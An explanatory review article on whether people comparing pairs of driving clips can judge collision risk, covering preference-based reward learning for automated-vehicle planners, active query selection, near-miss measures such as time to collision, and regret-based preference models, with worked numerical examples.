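# Can people judge collision risk by comparing driving clips?

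## Comparing driving clips, and what a reliable judgement would be

An automated vehicle's planner is the software that chooses the car's trajectory, meaning its path and its speed at each moment. Engineers can write rules for the planner, train it to copy human drivers, or train it on the judgements of people who watch driving. In the last method, people see two short clips of driving in the same situation and pick the better one, and a learning program uses many such choices to work out a formula for good driving. The formula helps with safety only if the choices carry some information about how likely each way of driving is to end in a crash.

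Two clips might each show a car joining a motorway from a slip road. In clip A, the car speeds up and moves smoothly into a gap just ahead of a lorry. In clip B, it eases off, brakes lightly, lets the lorry pass and joins behind it, losing a few seconds. Nobody crashes in either clip. The viewer, whom researchers call a rater, says only which clip is better.

These three studies gave raters different instructions, and none asked which car would crash more often. For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), a dataset of simulated traffic scenes, 65 people recruited online picked the video with the "more reasonable" driving, giving 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs. Raters in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) choose the more ethically appropriate sequence of actions. In the simulator study in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), the researchers told users to aim for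 safe and efficient driving.

### Why ask for a choice

Human demonstrations give a planner realistic driving to copy, but *The Reasonable Crowd* points out that they are hard to obtain for rare or dangerous scenes. In a simulator, researchers can send a pedestrian into the road and draw several ways for the car to respond without putting anyone at risk. Demonstrations are also sometimes misleading. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a thesis on teaching robots through comparisons, explains that machines are difficult to steer by hand and that people have habits that do not match what they want. For example, it cites earlier work suggesting that people want an automated car to be more timid than they are at the wheel.

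Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, decided against numeric scores because no widely accepted rubric exists for grading fine trade-offs, such as moving slightly out of lane to get round a stopped vehicle. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found comparisons easier for people than scores "in some domains". Their raters took three to five seconds to answer an average question, but they were judging Atari games and simulated robots, so their speed is not evidence that people can compare driving clips well.

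Simulated clips also lose information. *The Reasonable Crowd* reports that raters find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation, and that its renderings did not always make clear whether a collision had occurred.

### From answers to a planner

The learning program needs a reward function, a formula that gives each trajectory a score. The score usually depends on features, which are measured properties of the trajectory. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses seven features for driving, including speed, distance to other cars, and distance from the centre of the lane. The reward function gives each feature a weight, and the program looks for the weights that best explain the raters' choices.

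Suppose only speed and distance to other cars matter, each scored from 0 to 1. The merge ahead of the lorry (A) gets 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for distance. The merge behind it (B) gets 0.5 for speed and 0.8 for distance. With a weight of 5 on speed and 2 on distance, the rewards are R(A) = 4.5 + 0.6 = 5.1 and R(B) = 2.5 + 1.6 = 4.1.

A rater with these weights will not choose A every time, because people hesitate and make slips. So the program also needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that the rater picks one clip over the other. The standard one, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

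P(A preferred to B) = exp(bR(A)) / (exp(bR(A)) + exp(bR(B))).

The number b stands for the rater's consistency; Bıyık calls it the rationality coefficient. At b = 0 the rewards drop out and the rater tosses a coin. At b = 1 the one-point difference above gives A a probability of 0.73, and at b = 3 it gives 0.95. Swap the two weights, so that distance counts for 5 and speed for 2, and the rewards become 3.3 for A and 5.0 for B. The same rater at b = 1 would now pick A only about 15% of the time. (Other preference models exist, including some that allow the answer "about equal".)

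The program learns the weights from the raters' choices. It starts with a guess at the weights and uses them to compute the probability of each choice the raters made. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picked A and 1.31 when the rater picked B. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the total penalty over all answers.

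Christiano and colleagues corrected for rater error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however large the difference in reward. This matters for safety because it limits the probability of choosing the better clip to 95%, even when the other clip is terrible.

The next step is to train the planner. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. The system acts and adjusts itself to collect more predicted reward. The program selects pairs of one- to two-second clips of the system's recent behaviour and sends them to a rater, giving priority to pairs on which its own estimates disagree (a simple form of active query selection). The program also refits the reward function to all the answers so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's behaviour, and the fitted reward function scored the rest. So if raters overlook a kind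 of danger, the planner keeps training on a score that omits it.

Researchers still use this method. *The Ethical Decision Head* applies the same model and the same penalty to pairs of simulated drives. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, and record reasons for their choice. Training then adds the reward learned from the raters to a separate reward for completing the task. This lets designers put safety back in by hand, but leaves open whether the learned reward contributed any.

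### Collision risk and the single clip

Collision risk here means the probability of a crash if the same driving were repeated many times. Some studies also weight this probability by the crash's severity. Everything the car does not control can vary between repetitions. For example, the lorry driver is sometimes looking at a phone, the road is sometimes wet, and a motorcyclist is sometimes in the blind spot.

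A clip shows only one of those repetitions. Suppose merging ahead of the lorry ends in a crash once in 10,000 times and merging behind it once in a million. The first is a hundred times as dangerous, yet a rater who sees one clip of each will almost certainly see no crash. Even a person who watched the riskier merge 10,000 times would have a 37% chance of never seeing one. A crash can mislead too, because somebody else can hit a careful driver at a green light.

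Traffic engineers have long had the same trouble with real roads. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008), a US government report on judging the safety of junctions, criticises the usual measure, the number and severity of crashes over time, as slow to reveal a problem because crashes are infrequent and random. The report uses narrowly averted collisions instead.

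### Near misses and how to measure them

A near miss is an event that almost became a crash. Engineers often speak of a traffic conflict, which *Surrogate Safety Measures from Traffic Simulation Models* defines as an interaction in which one vehicle must take evasive action to avoid a collision. The case for counting such events rests on the premise that conflicts share failure mechanisms with crashes and happen more often, as *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at signalised junctions, states.

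The most common measure of closeness is time to collision, the time left before two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. When one vehicle is behind another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, as in *hia-gat* (2026), a study of motorway conflicts. If the merging car enters 12 metres ahead of the lorry at 19 metres per second and the lorry is travelling at 25, the closing speed is 6 metres per second and the time to collision is 2 seconds.

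Drivers with the same 2-second time to collision may need to brake very differently. The lorry driver in this example needs to brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle. A driver 40 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 20 metres per second also has 2 seconds, but must brake at 5 metres per second squared, which is hard. Engineers therefore also use the deceleration needed to avoid the crash. Time to collision misses some risks too. A car five metres behind another at exactly the same speed has no time to collision, because the distance between them isn't shrinking, yet even light braking by the car in front could cause a crash.

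For paths that cross, engineers use post-encroachment time, the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a car reaches the crossing point 0.7 seconds after a cyclist clears it, the post-encroachment time is 0.7 seconds. *PRISA* (2026), which describes a roadside sensor system for junctions, reviews earlier work and assigns time to collision to rear-end situations and post-encroachment time to crossing, merging or diverging paths. It also cites validation studies in which conflicts counted in simulation correlated with recorded crashes at signalised junctions. These measures are stand-ins for collision risk, so agreement between them and a rater's judgements would be good but not conclusive evidence that the rater perceives risk.

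### Agreement is not accuracy

Reliability is how much raters agree with one another and with their own earlier answers. Validity is how closely their ratings match what they are meant to measure, in this case collision risk. Judgements can have either one without the other.

Raters can be perfectly reliable and still all be wrong about risk. For example, two clips might show a car passing a parked van on a residential street. In the first, the car holds a steady 50 kilometres an hour in the centre of its lane. In the second, it slows to 25, a little abruptly, and moves out. All ten raters might prefer the first clip, and prefer it again a week later. No child runs out in either clip, but over enough repetitions a child sometimes would, and the faster car would hit the child far more often.

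Adding more raters does not correct a blind spot they share. *The Reasonable Crowd* collected an average of about 24 answers per pair and combined them into one verdict, partly to reduce noise. If each of 25 independent raters has a 60% chance of picking the safer clip, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If a shared blind spot lowers each rater's chance to 40%, that figure falls to about 15%.

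Agreement between people is evidence that their judgements are reliable, but not that they measure risk correctly. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* found that users' learned driving preferences were very similar. For the *DriveCritic* test set, one author labelled every pair against a written guideline and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. This makes the labels consistent by design, but no more valid as a measure of risk. Reliability still matters, because answers that change at random cannot measure anything.

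### What raters would have to be able to do

Comparisons between clips can carry information about collision risk only if raters can do three things. They must be able to judge how close a near miss was, for example by telling a merge with two seconds to spare from one with four. They must account for hidden hazards, such as a child behind a van. They must also account for rare events, such as a lorry driver failing to brake, even though the driver brakes in nearly every clip they watch.

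Only a near miss is visible in the clip itself, so a researcher can compute the time to collision from the trajectories and check the rater's judgement against it. When the hazard is hidden or rare, the clip may show no sign of it. The rater then has to rely on knowledge of roads, and the researcher needs a standard from outside the clip, such as many simulated runs of the same scene with a child present in some of them.

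People can misjudge even what is visible. In the simulated driving task in Bıyık's thesis, one user regarded some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable for the sake of speed. Another preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road.

Raters' choices may mainly reflect a preference for smooth, assertive driving (faster, with shorter gaps and less waiting) rather than a judgement of collision risk. The method allows this because the preference model fits whatever raters like. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) collected 1,429 preferences in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to teach a reward function that puts speed first, and another 118 to teach aggressive and timid styles. A planner can also learn a style without pairwise comparisons. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025)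 rewarded a planner for staying close to recorded human driving of a chosen style, and reports that its trajectories became more aggressive.

Some evidence suggests that raters do not simply prefer assertive driving. When the two paths in a *DriveCritic* test pair differed only in progress, the annotator chose the slower, human-driven one in 304 of 503 cases (60.4%). These are one expert's judgements, and a rater may prefer the cautious path without estimating crash probability, for example because the merge behind the lorry looks polite.

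Safe driving is often smooth, so a rater who judges risk and one who judges style will give the same answer on most pairs. They will differ only when the smoother or quicker clip is also more dangerous, as with the parked van.

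## Learning a driving reward by choosing which clips to compare

A rater has to watch two clips to make one comparison, and the answer carries at most one bit of information. From 2017 on, researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and elsewhere tried to learn more from each answer by choosing the pairs carefully, an approach called active query selection. The choice of pairs also determines which dangers a rater sees. The method updates its estimate of the reward function by a simple formula after each answer, so one can trace exactly how the estimate changes when a rater misjudges a gap.

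### The method of 2017

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) note in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that the reward function a program learns depends strongly on the situations it encounters in training, so their program generates the traffic situation as well as the two trajectories. Sadigh (2017) describes the method in full in the thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, and adds that such a program can even make raters choose between two bad outcomes.

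The reward is a weighted sum of features, and Sadigh uses five. They cover closeness to the road's edge, keeping to a lane, speed relative to the limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. The program does not settle on one guess at the weights. It keeps a belief, meaning a probability for every possible set of weights, and at the start it treats all sets up to a fixed overall size as equally likely. (Doubling every weight would not change which clip has the higher reward, so the size limit costs little.)

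To make a question, the program fixes the starting positions and the other car's movements, then searches for two ways of steering and accelerating through the scene. It wants a pair whose answer will rule out as many sets of weights as possible. When an answer arrives, the program multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. Sets that fit the answer badly lose most of their probability. The total lost is the volume removed, and since the program cannot know the answer beforehand, it looks for the pair that maximises the smaller of the two possible losses:

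max over pairs of min( E[1 − P(A preferred)], E[1 − P(B preferred)] ),

where E is the average over the current belief. It computes that average from a sample of weight sets. After the update it starts again with the new belief, and it stops after a number of questions that the researchers fix in advance.

Choosing one pair at a time is greedy because it ignores later questions. Sadigh proves that greedy selection, given about three times as many questions, removes at least 95% of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove. The proof leaves out errors from sampling and from the search for pairs, and it assumes that raters follow the preference model. It guarantees that the belief narrows quickly, but the belief can still be wrong if the answers are poor.

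In simulation, the method did well at learning a simulated rater's weights, which were known to the researchers but hidden from the method. Sadigh measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones, on a scale that starts at 0 and reaches 1 for a perfect match. Questions invented by the method did better than both randomly sampled situations and a search through a ready-made set of pairs.

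The rater has to wait while the computer searches for each pair of clips. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) shortens the wait by selecting several pairs at once, using approximations that also keep the number of comparisons low. But the reward estimate isn't updated between comparisons in a batch, so they can all cover the same uncertainty about the reward.

### One answer, worked through

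In this example, the two merges from the previous section are described by two features, speed and clearance (the distance to other cars, scored so that more is better). Clip A, ahead of the lorry, has the features (1.0, 0.2), and clip B, behind it, has (0.5, 0.8). The program considers just three equally likely sets of weights and uses the standard preference model with b = 1.

| Weights (speed, clearance) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of picking A | Belief after the rater picks A |
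|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| (1, 1) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| (0, 2) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The last column is each chance of picking A divided by the sum of those chances, 1.44. One answer has raised the probability that the rater cares only about speed from a third to a half, and halved the probability that they care only about clearance. If the rater had picked B, the probabilities would have been 0.17, 0.34 and 0.49.

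Suppose the rater cares only about clearance but misreads it. Because the lorry is closing from behind and the view flattens distance, the gap in clip A looks like 0.9 instead of 0.2. To this rater, A is worth 1.8 and B 1.6, so they pick A slightly more often than B. The program uses the measured clearance of 0.2, so it makes the update in the table, and the most safety-minded of the three raters looks like the one who loves speed.

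The preference model does not account for a steady misreading of gaps. The number b allows only for mistakes that become rarer as the real difference in reward grows, and a steady misreading does not follow that pattern. If it leads the rater to choose the closer merge ten times in a row on pairs like this one, the belief in (2, 0) rises to about 99%, so more answers make the program more certain without making the reward function safer.

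*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* adds a follow-up question that could correct this error. After each choice, raters say which feature was most responsible for it. The program treats the reason as further evidence, assuming that raters are more likely to name a feature when it has a large weight and differs a lot between the clips. If the example uses the same consistency for both answers, a rater who picks A and gives clearance as the reason moves the beliefs to roughly 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, almost back to where they started. The reason cancels the false lesson from the choice, but the program has then learned almost nothing from the question and does not flag the contradiction between the two answers. If the rater names speed instead, the program's belief that the rater likes speed grows stronger.

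Raters also seemed to choose more consistently when they gave reasons. In a pilot with a few users, the researchers estimated b at 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a reason. When two clips differ by one point in reward, a rater at 1.6 picks the better one 83% of the time, and a rater at 5.65 almost always does. The researchers' explanation has little to do with reflection. Their program chose pairs that differed in only a few features, and such pairs may be easier to compare. Consistently misreading gaps would also raise b as much as judging them well.

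Researchers were still using the idea in 2026, in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*.

### Why the best question can be the hardest to answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a central flaw in the 2017 method. In *Asking Easy Questions*, they proved that a pair of identical clips gets the highest possible volume removal score.

The merges show how this happens. Averaged over the three sets of weights, the rater picks A with probability 0.48, so either answer removes at least 0.48 of the volume, which is the question's score. If clip B is instead a second copy of clip A, every set of weights predicts an even choice, and either answer removes half the volume. This useless question scores 0.50, higher than the useful one. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal worked in practice only because the search for the best pair tends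 to get stuck at other pairs that score lower but are more informative.

Comparing nearly identical options is also a problem. In their example, a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, with speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Asking people to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would split the possibilities in half, but no onlooker can tell those speeds apart.

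The trouble comes from looking for pairs whose answer the program cannot predict. An answer can be unpredictable because the program does not yet know what the rater wants, which is a good reason to ask. It can also be unpredictable because the rater cannot decide, and then the answer is close to a coin toss. Volume removal does not separate the two cases. Information gain does, and Bıyık and colleagues wrote it as a subtraction:

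information gain = H(answer) − average over the belief of H(answer given the weights).

H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. It is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is high when the program cannot predict the answer. The second is high when the answer would be uncertain even if the person's weights were known. Subtracting it favours questions that people with different weights would answer firmly but differently. The two merges score 1.00 − 0.87 = 0.13 bits, and two identical clips score 1 − 1 = 0.

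In a driving simulation with artificial raters, choosing clips by information gain instead of volume removal reduced the average number of wrong answers per rater from 5.3 to 3.5. When the raters could also answer "about equal", the averages fell to 1.7 for information gain and 2.2 for volume removal. A wrong answer is one that contradicts the rater's own hidden reward function, so these figures count mistakes in expressing a preference and are unrelated to crashes.

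Bıyık and colleagues tested both formulas on people. Each participant first ranked the features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 15 questions from each formula in mixed order, without knowing which formula each came from. They rated the information-gain questions easier to answer, and volume removal produced significantly more pairs of driving clips that they could not tell apart. At the end, they preferred the driving based on their answers to the information-gain questions.

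A pair of clips that counts as easy in the formula may still be hard to judge for collision risk. The formula treats a pair as easy when the clips' rewards, computed from measured features, are far apart, which assumes that the rater reads those features correctly. For a rater who cares about clearance, clips with clearances of 0.2 and 0.8 count as clearly different, even if the camera angle makes the gaps look the same. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as accurate as its model of the person answering.

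The "about equal" option does not fully solve this. In the researchers' model, raters are more likely to choose it as the difference in reward shrinks, and a threshold sets the smallest difference they notice. Suppose someone cannot see which merge leaves more room and so answers "about equal". With the threshold the researchers used in simulation, the beliefs in the example become 0.32, 0.39 and 0.29. The program treats the rater's failure to see the difference as evidence that they value speed and clearance about equally.

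Comparing two clips with the same speed but clearances of 0.2 and 0.8 would directly expose a misjudged gap. None of the three sets of weights favours the smaller gap, so a rater who keeps choosing it has probably misperceived it. But the three sets make rather similar predictions about this pair, and its information gain is only about 0.04 bits, a third of the gain from the merges. A program that maximises information about the weights will therefore mostly skip the pairs that best test the rater's perception, and researchers would have to add them by hand.

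### When to stop asking

The 2017 method stops after a fixed number of questions. Bıyık and colleagues replaced this limit with a penalty for each question, which can represent the rater's time or how hard the pair is to interpret. They subtract the penalty from the question's information gain. The program asks the question with the highest remaining value and stops as soon as that value falls below zero.

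Stopping there is optimal because a question is on average worth less the more answers the program already has. A stark pair, in which one clip has features (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1), is worth 0.32 bits before any answers and 0.27 bits after the rater has picked the merge ahead of the lorry. If a question must be worth more than 0.3 bits to be asked, and this is the best pair available, the program would have asked about it at the start and would stop now.

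Bıyık and colleagues also tested a selection rule that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than the others, because people may find these easier to interpret. In the pilot above, answers were steadier for similar pairs.

The rule can also end the questioning too early. It measures how much the program can still learn about the weights, assuming the model interpreted past answers correctly. After the ten misjudged merges, the stark pair is expected to provide only about 0.01 bits of information. The program would then stop asking, with nearly all the probability assigned to a reward function that ignores clearance.

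### Which dangers reach the rater

Choosing pairs by information gain also favours extreme clips. The stark pair above gives more than twice as much information as the merges because its features are as far apart as possible. At the extreme, a clearance of zero means that the cars are touching. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a real run of the method, in which the program asked a person to choose between a car that repeatedly crashed into another vehicle and a car that left the road and began to drive backwards.

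The program can learn something about the weights for avoiding collisions and staying on the road when people compare two terrible drives, but it learns nothing about the finer judgement needed for a near miss, because people can see that both drives are terrible without estimating risk.

Katz and colleagues wanted realistic clips, so they changed how the program makes pairs. It draws two sets of weights from the belief, favouring sets that are both probable and different from each other. For each set, it then finds the trajectory that a driver with those weights would like best, so the rater is in effect choosing between two drivers with different preferences. The drawback is that the program no longer picks the pair with the greatest information gain.

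*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* had already built its questions in this way, and its researchers went further in shaping what raters could see. Seven features enter their reward function:

- closeness to the centre of the lane
- closeness to the edge of the road
- alignment with the direction of the road
- distance to other cars
- speed
- being in the right-hand lane
- a penalty for driving in reverse

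The researchers computed a pool of 7,000 questions in advance from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations. They got the reward functions by drawing candidates at random and discarding unsuitable ones, including those that encouraged the car to crash.

The designers removed the crash-seeking drivers before anyone watched a clip. This was sensible, but it limits what the raters' answers can show. If the learned reward function then produces driving that avoids crashes, the filter is partly responsible, and the answers alone are not evidence that raters can recognise a dangerous driver. Katz and colleagues used a similar safeguard. They defined every feature so that higher values are better and allowed no negative weights, so a rater's answers could reduce the weight on collision avoidance to zero but could not make the reward favour collisions.

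The features are another limitation. None of the seven describes a hidden pedestrian, so if a rater picks the slower clip because they notice a child behind a parked van, the program can only treat the choice as a dislike of speed.

Features for closeness can also be crude. Katz and colleagues score collision avoidance with −exp(−(7x² + 3y²)), where x is the sideways distance between the cars and y the distance along the road, in units that put lane centres 0.17 apart. Two cars in the same place score −1, and two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes, which is ordinary traffic, score −0.82. The feature therefore treats a crash as only slightly worse than driving alongside another car, and no weight learned from a rater's choices can change the ratio between the two scores. The formula also leaves out speed, so closing fast on another car scores the same as following it steadily at the same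 distance.

Katz and colleagues used raters' answers to learn a new feature as well as the weights. They trained a small neural network on each person's answers and added its output to four hand-written features. The network's inputs were the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car. For one participant, the new feature's value dropped close to the other car and outside the lanes, and peaked just to the left of the other car. The researchers interpreted this peak as a wish to keep up with traffic.

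The network's only input was distance, which did not show whether the other car was ahead or behind. In a further experiment, the researchers added the distance between the cars along the road divided by the difference in their speeds, which is the time to collision apart from its sign. With this input, the same participant's feature favoured being ahead of the other car over being behind it. The effect varied between participants, and the researchers left the input's role for later work. Of the studies in this section, this experiment comes closest to connecting raters' choices with a measure that engineers use for near misses. It shows that a reward function can use time to collision as an input, but not that raters judge it correctly.

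### Asking during the drive

In all of these methods, the program learns first and the car drives afterwards. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, asked the questions during the drive. At certain moments, the person chooses between two actions the car could take, such as slowing down behind the car in front or moving right to overtake, instead of comparing two finished clips.

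Before the drive, the program trains on many driving tasks that differ in preferred lane, speed range, acceleration and following distance. For each task, it learns how good every action is in every situation. During the drive, it keeps a probability for each task and updates these probabilities after each answer with the same kind of preference model.

The program also needs to decide when a question is worth the interruption. The researchers use the expected value of information, which is the average improvement in expected future reward from getting an answer. The program computes this value for the available pairs of actions and asks about the best pair only if its value exceeds a threshold. Unlike information gain, which counts any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, this measure counts only the effect on expected reward, so the program doesn't ask about uncertainties that matter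 little to the drive. The researchers note that their formula is an approximation that ignores any later questions in the same drive.

Myers and colleagues give avoiding an accident as an example of when it is worth interrupting a person with a question. But the program calculates a question's value only from the rewards it has already learned, so it would not ask about a rare hazard that none of its training tasks treated as dangerous. The method also assumes that the person answers immediately, which the researchers recognise as a problem in city traffic.

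### What counted as success

The studies also differ in whom they asked, what those people saw, and how the researchers decided that learning had worked.

| Study | People and questions | What they saw | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh | Participants in a laboratory, 10 questions each | Two simulated paths for one car near another | Ratings of the resulting driving on a 7-point scale |
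| *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* | 10 students with at least a year of driving, 20 questions per method | Two simulated trajectories near one other car | Choices and ratings of the learned driving in 10 new scenes |
| Bıyık and colleagues | 15 people, 30 questions in the driving task | Two trajectories in a two-dimensional driving simulator | Ease of answering, and preference for the final driving |
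| Katz and colleagues | 15 licensed drivers, 100 questions to learn from and 75 to test on | Two simulated paths, always with the same movement by the other car | Share of test answers predicted correctly |
| Myers and colleagues | 22 people, 5 drives per method | A simulated highway, with choices between two actions | Ratings, match with stated speed and lane, number of questions |

Most of these measures record whether people like the resulting driving. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, participants chose the driving learned from choices with reasons 74% of the time over the driving learned from choices alone. They also rated it higher as "the right combination of safety and efficiency". That is the only safety rating in the table, and it came from the same people whose judgement had trained the reward function. Someone who underestimates gaps when comparing clips will probably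 also underestimate them when rating the learned driving.

Myers and colleagues had a partly independent standard for checking what the program learned, because participants stated their preferred speed and lane before the drive. Among those who put speed first, the car's average speed differed from the preferred one by about 8%, compared with 15% and 11% for the two simpler methods of asking. This is good evidence that the program learned what these participants wanted.

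Testing whether a model can predict people's answers is stricter than asking whether they approve of it. Katz and colleagues' neural feature improved the predictions for 14 of their 15 participants, by 2% to 21%. But a model can also predict a person's mistakes. If a rater always thinks an approaching lorry is farther away than it is, a reward function that has learned this error will correctly predict the rater's next answer, while one that tracks collision risk will not.

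Sadigh's participants preferred the driving from their learned weights, but most of them had very similar weights. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the limited features and simulator. The estimate of each participant's weights also started from the same reference belief, which ten answers can shift only by a limited amount. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that people share a correct sense of risk.

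None of the measures in the table is a crash rate. Sadigh illustrates the comparison with a question about which of two trajectories is safer, but the study evaluates the result by how much people like it.

Katz and colleagues checked whether the learned driving was safe. For each participant, they generated 10,000 trajectories in the study's only scene and took the one with the highest reward. With the hand-written features alone, the best paths were nearly identical, except that one began in reverse because that participant had often chosen clips of a car reversing. With the neural feature added, the best paths differed more from person to person, and the researchers report that all but one stayed on the road and avoided collisions. The exception belonged to the participant whose answers the hand-written features had predicted best. A single run of a scene in which the other car always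 moves the same way can reveal a reward function that leads the car into traffic, but not a danger that only rarely ends in a crash.

One chapter of Sadigh's thesis comes closer to a crash test, but it uses the learned reward function differently, to describe the human driver in the next car. The automated car plans around what that driver is expected to do, and Sadigh examines what happens if the real person departs slightly from the description. The method uses comparisons to estimate how large the error in the description could be, then searches within that margin for the human behaviour that is worst for the automated car, such as a small swerve that leads to a collision. This tests whether a planner stays safe when the reward function is inaccurate, and it would be a useful check on a reward function learned from clips. It does not show whether the raters perceived the danger, and Sadigh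 cautions that the preferences people reveal in comparisons may differ from the reward that guides their own driving.

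## What a comparison of two clips cannot reveal in theory

Better questions and better models of the rater can only recover information that the answers contain. Some of what determines collision risk may never affect the answers, and simple arithmetic and a few theorems show how much may be missing.

### Too few crashes to count

Suppose one driving style crashes 2 times per million miles and another crashes 4 times (both rates are illustrative). A 10-second clip at 30 mph covers 0.083 miles, so 7,000 clips of each style cover 583 miles. The expected number of crashes is about 0.001 in the first set and 0.002 in the second, so almost certainly neither set contains a crash. If the second style crashed 40 times per million miles instead of 4, and its uneventful clips looked the same, the raters would give the same answers.

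Telling the two styles apart by crash counts alone would require about 11 million miles of driving in each style, or nearly 140 million clips per style. This assumes the usual standard for comparing two counts, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe the same problem for planners that learn directly from driving data. Most samples carry no information about dangerous events, yet they add noise to the estimate of how the planner should change. If one sample in a million is critical, then under a simplifying assumption the variance of that estimate is at least a million times what it would be if the ordinary samples contributed nothing. Liu and Feng add that the planner has to learn from near misses as well as crashes, because crashes provide penalties but no rewards for escaping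 danger.

Raters can therefore separate the two styles only through visible precursors of crashes, such as hard braking or a short gap. These may also be rare. If each crash comes with 1,000 visible near misses, one set of 7,000 clips contains about one near miss and the other about two. At 10,000 near misses per crash, the sets contain about 12 and 23, which is enough for an attentive rater to notice something. The same number of precursors also has to imply the same crash risk in both styles. A planner that brakes hard for every doubtful pedestrian may produce more hard braking but fewer crashes, and a rater who penalizes the braking will then rank the styles in the wrong order.

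Comparing clips of emergencies staged in a simulator cannot reveal how often a style of driving leads to an emergency, because the researchers chose how often emergencies occur. The raters' answers show only which response they prefer once the emergency has begun, such as when a pedestrian is already in the road.

### The child who does not step out

Some risks have no precursor, as with the parked van from the first section. Suppose both cars now hold a steady speed, one at 20 mph and the other at 35, and again nobody steps out.

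With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the slower car needs about 15 metres to stop (9 while the driver or computer reacts and 6 while braking). The faster car needs about 33 metres (16 and 17). If a child appears 20 metres ahead, the slower car stops with 5 metres to spare. The faster car has 4 metres left when its brakes come on, and it hits the child at about 30 mph.

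A rater who scores only what happened has no reason to pick the slower clip. The slower car takes 11.2 seconds to cover 100 metres and the faster one takes 6.4. Neither car touches anything or brakes, so the faster clip is better on time and equal on everything else.

### Scoring outcomes and scoring decisions

The usual preference model describes exactly this rater. It assumes that people add up the rewards collected during the clip, a sum that researchers call the return, and tend to pick the clip with the higher sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that such a rater approves of bad decisions with lucky outcomes, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. They propose that people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. They call the shortfall regret, and for a whole clip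 it is

regret = sum over the clip of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

V*(s) is the expected total reward from situation s if the car drives as well as possible from then on. Q*(s, a) is the expected total if the car first takes action a and then drives as well as possible. Both are averages over everything that could happen next, including the child, so the best action has zero regret even when it turns out badly.

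The van example shows how much the two models can differ. Suppose each second adds a penalty of 1 point, hitting a child adds a million, and a child steps out at the critical distance once in 100,000 passes. The expected penalty for the faster pass is then 6.4 points for time plus 10 for the risk of hitting a child. If the car can choose only between these two speeds, 20 mph is better by 5.2 points.

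| What the rater judges | 20 mph | 35 mph | Chance of picking the 35 mph clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return: what happened in the clip | −11.2 | −6.4 | 99% |
| Regret: quality of the decision (lower is better) | 0 | 5.2 | 0.5% |
| Change in expected return: how much better off the car ended up | 0 | +4.8 | 99% |

The third row shows a quantity that is closely related to regret and easy to confuse with it. It equals the rewards in the clip plus the value of the situation at the end, minus the value at the start. When nothing in the task depends on chance, it ranks clips the same way regret does. On a real road, the faster car scores better for being lucky, because both cars end the clip safely past the van. Knox and colleagues recognise this weakness in their own simpler formula, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed.

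This changes if the clip stops while the danger is still ahead. Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars moving fast near a brick wall. One is heading straight for the wall when the clip ends, and the other escapes with a scrape. The return model ranks the car that is about to crash higher, because only the scrape has lowered the return so far. Regret ranks the scraped car higher, and so does the change in expected return if chance plays no part. Whether a risk counts can therefore depend on where the clip is cut.

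Only the regret model can therefore capture a risk that the car has already passed without harm, because it assumes that the rater knows the risk. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons from raters who judge by regret, a program recovers a reward function with the same best behaviour as the raters' own. This works because only the best actions have zero regret, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are best. But they also assume that people recognise good and bad decisions when they see them, which is less likely in areas where people lack expertise.

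If the rater thinks a child steps out once in a million passes instead of once in 100,000, the expected penalty for the faster pass drops from 10 points to 1. The rater now picks the faster clip 98% of the time, while still believing that hitting a child is as bad as a million seconds of delay. A program that uses the regret model with the correct frequency will fit those answers with a penalty of only 100,000 points for hitting a child. The learned reward function therefore undervalues a child's safety by a factor of ten, the same factor by which the rater misjudged the probability.

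*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces perfect driving in the regret model with the driving that the rater believes the car is capable of.

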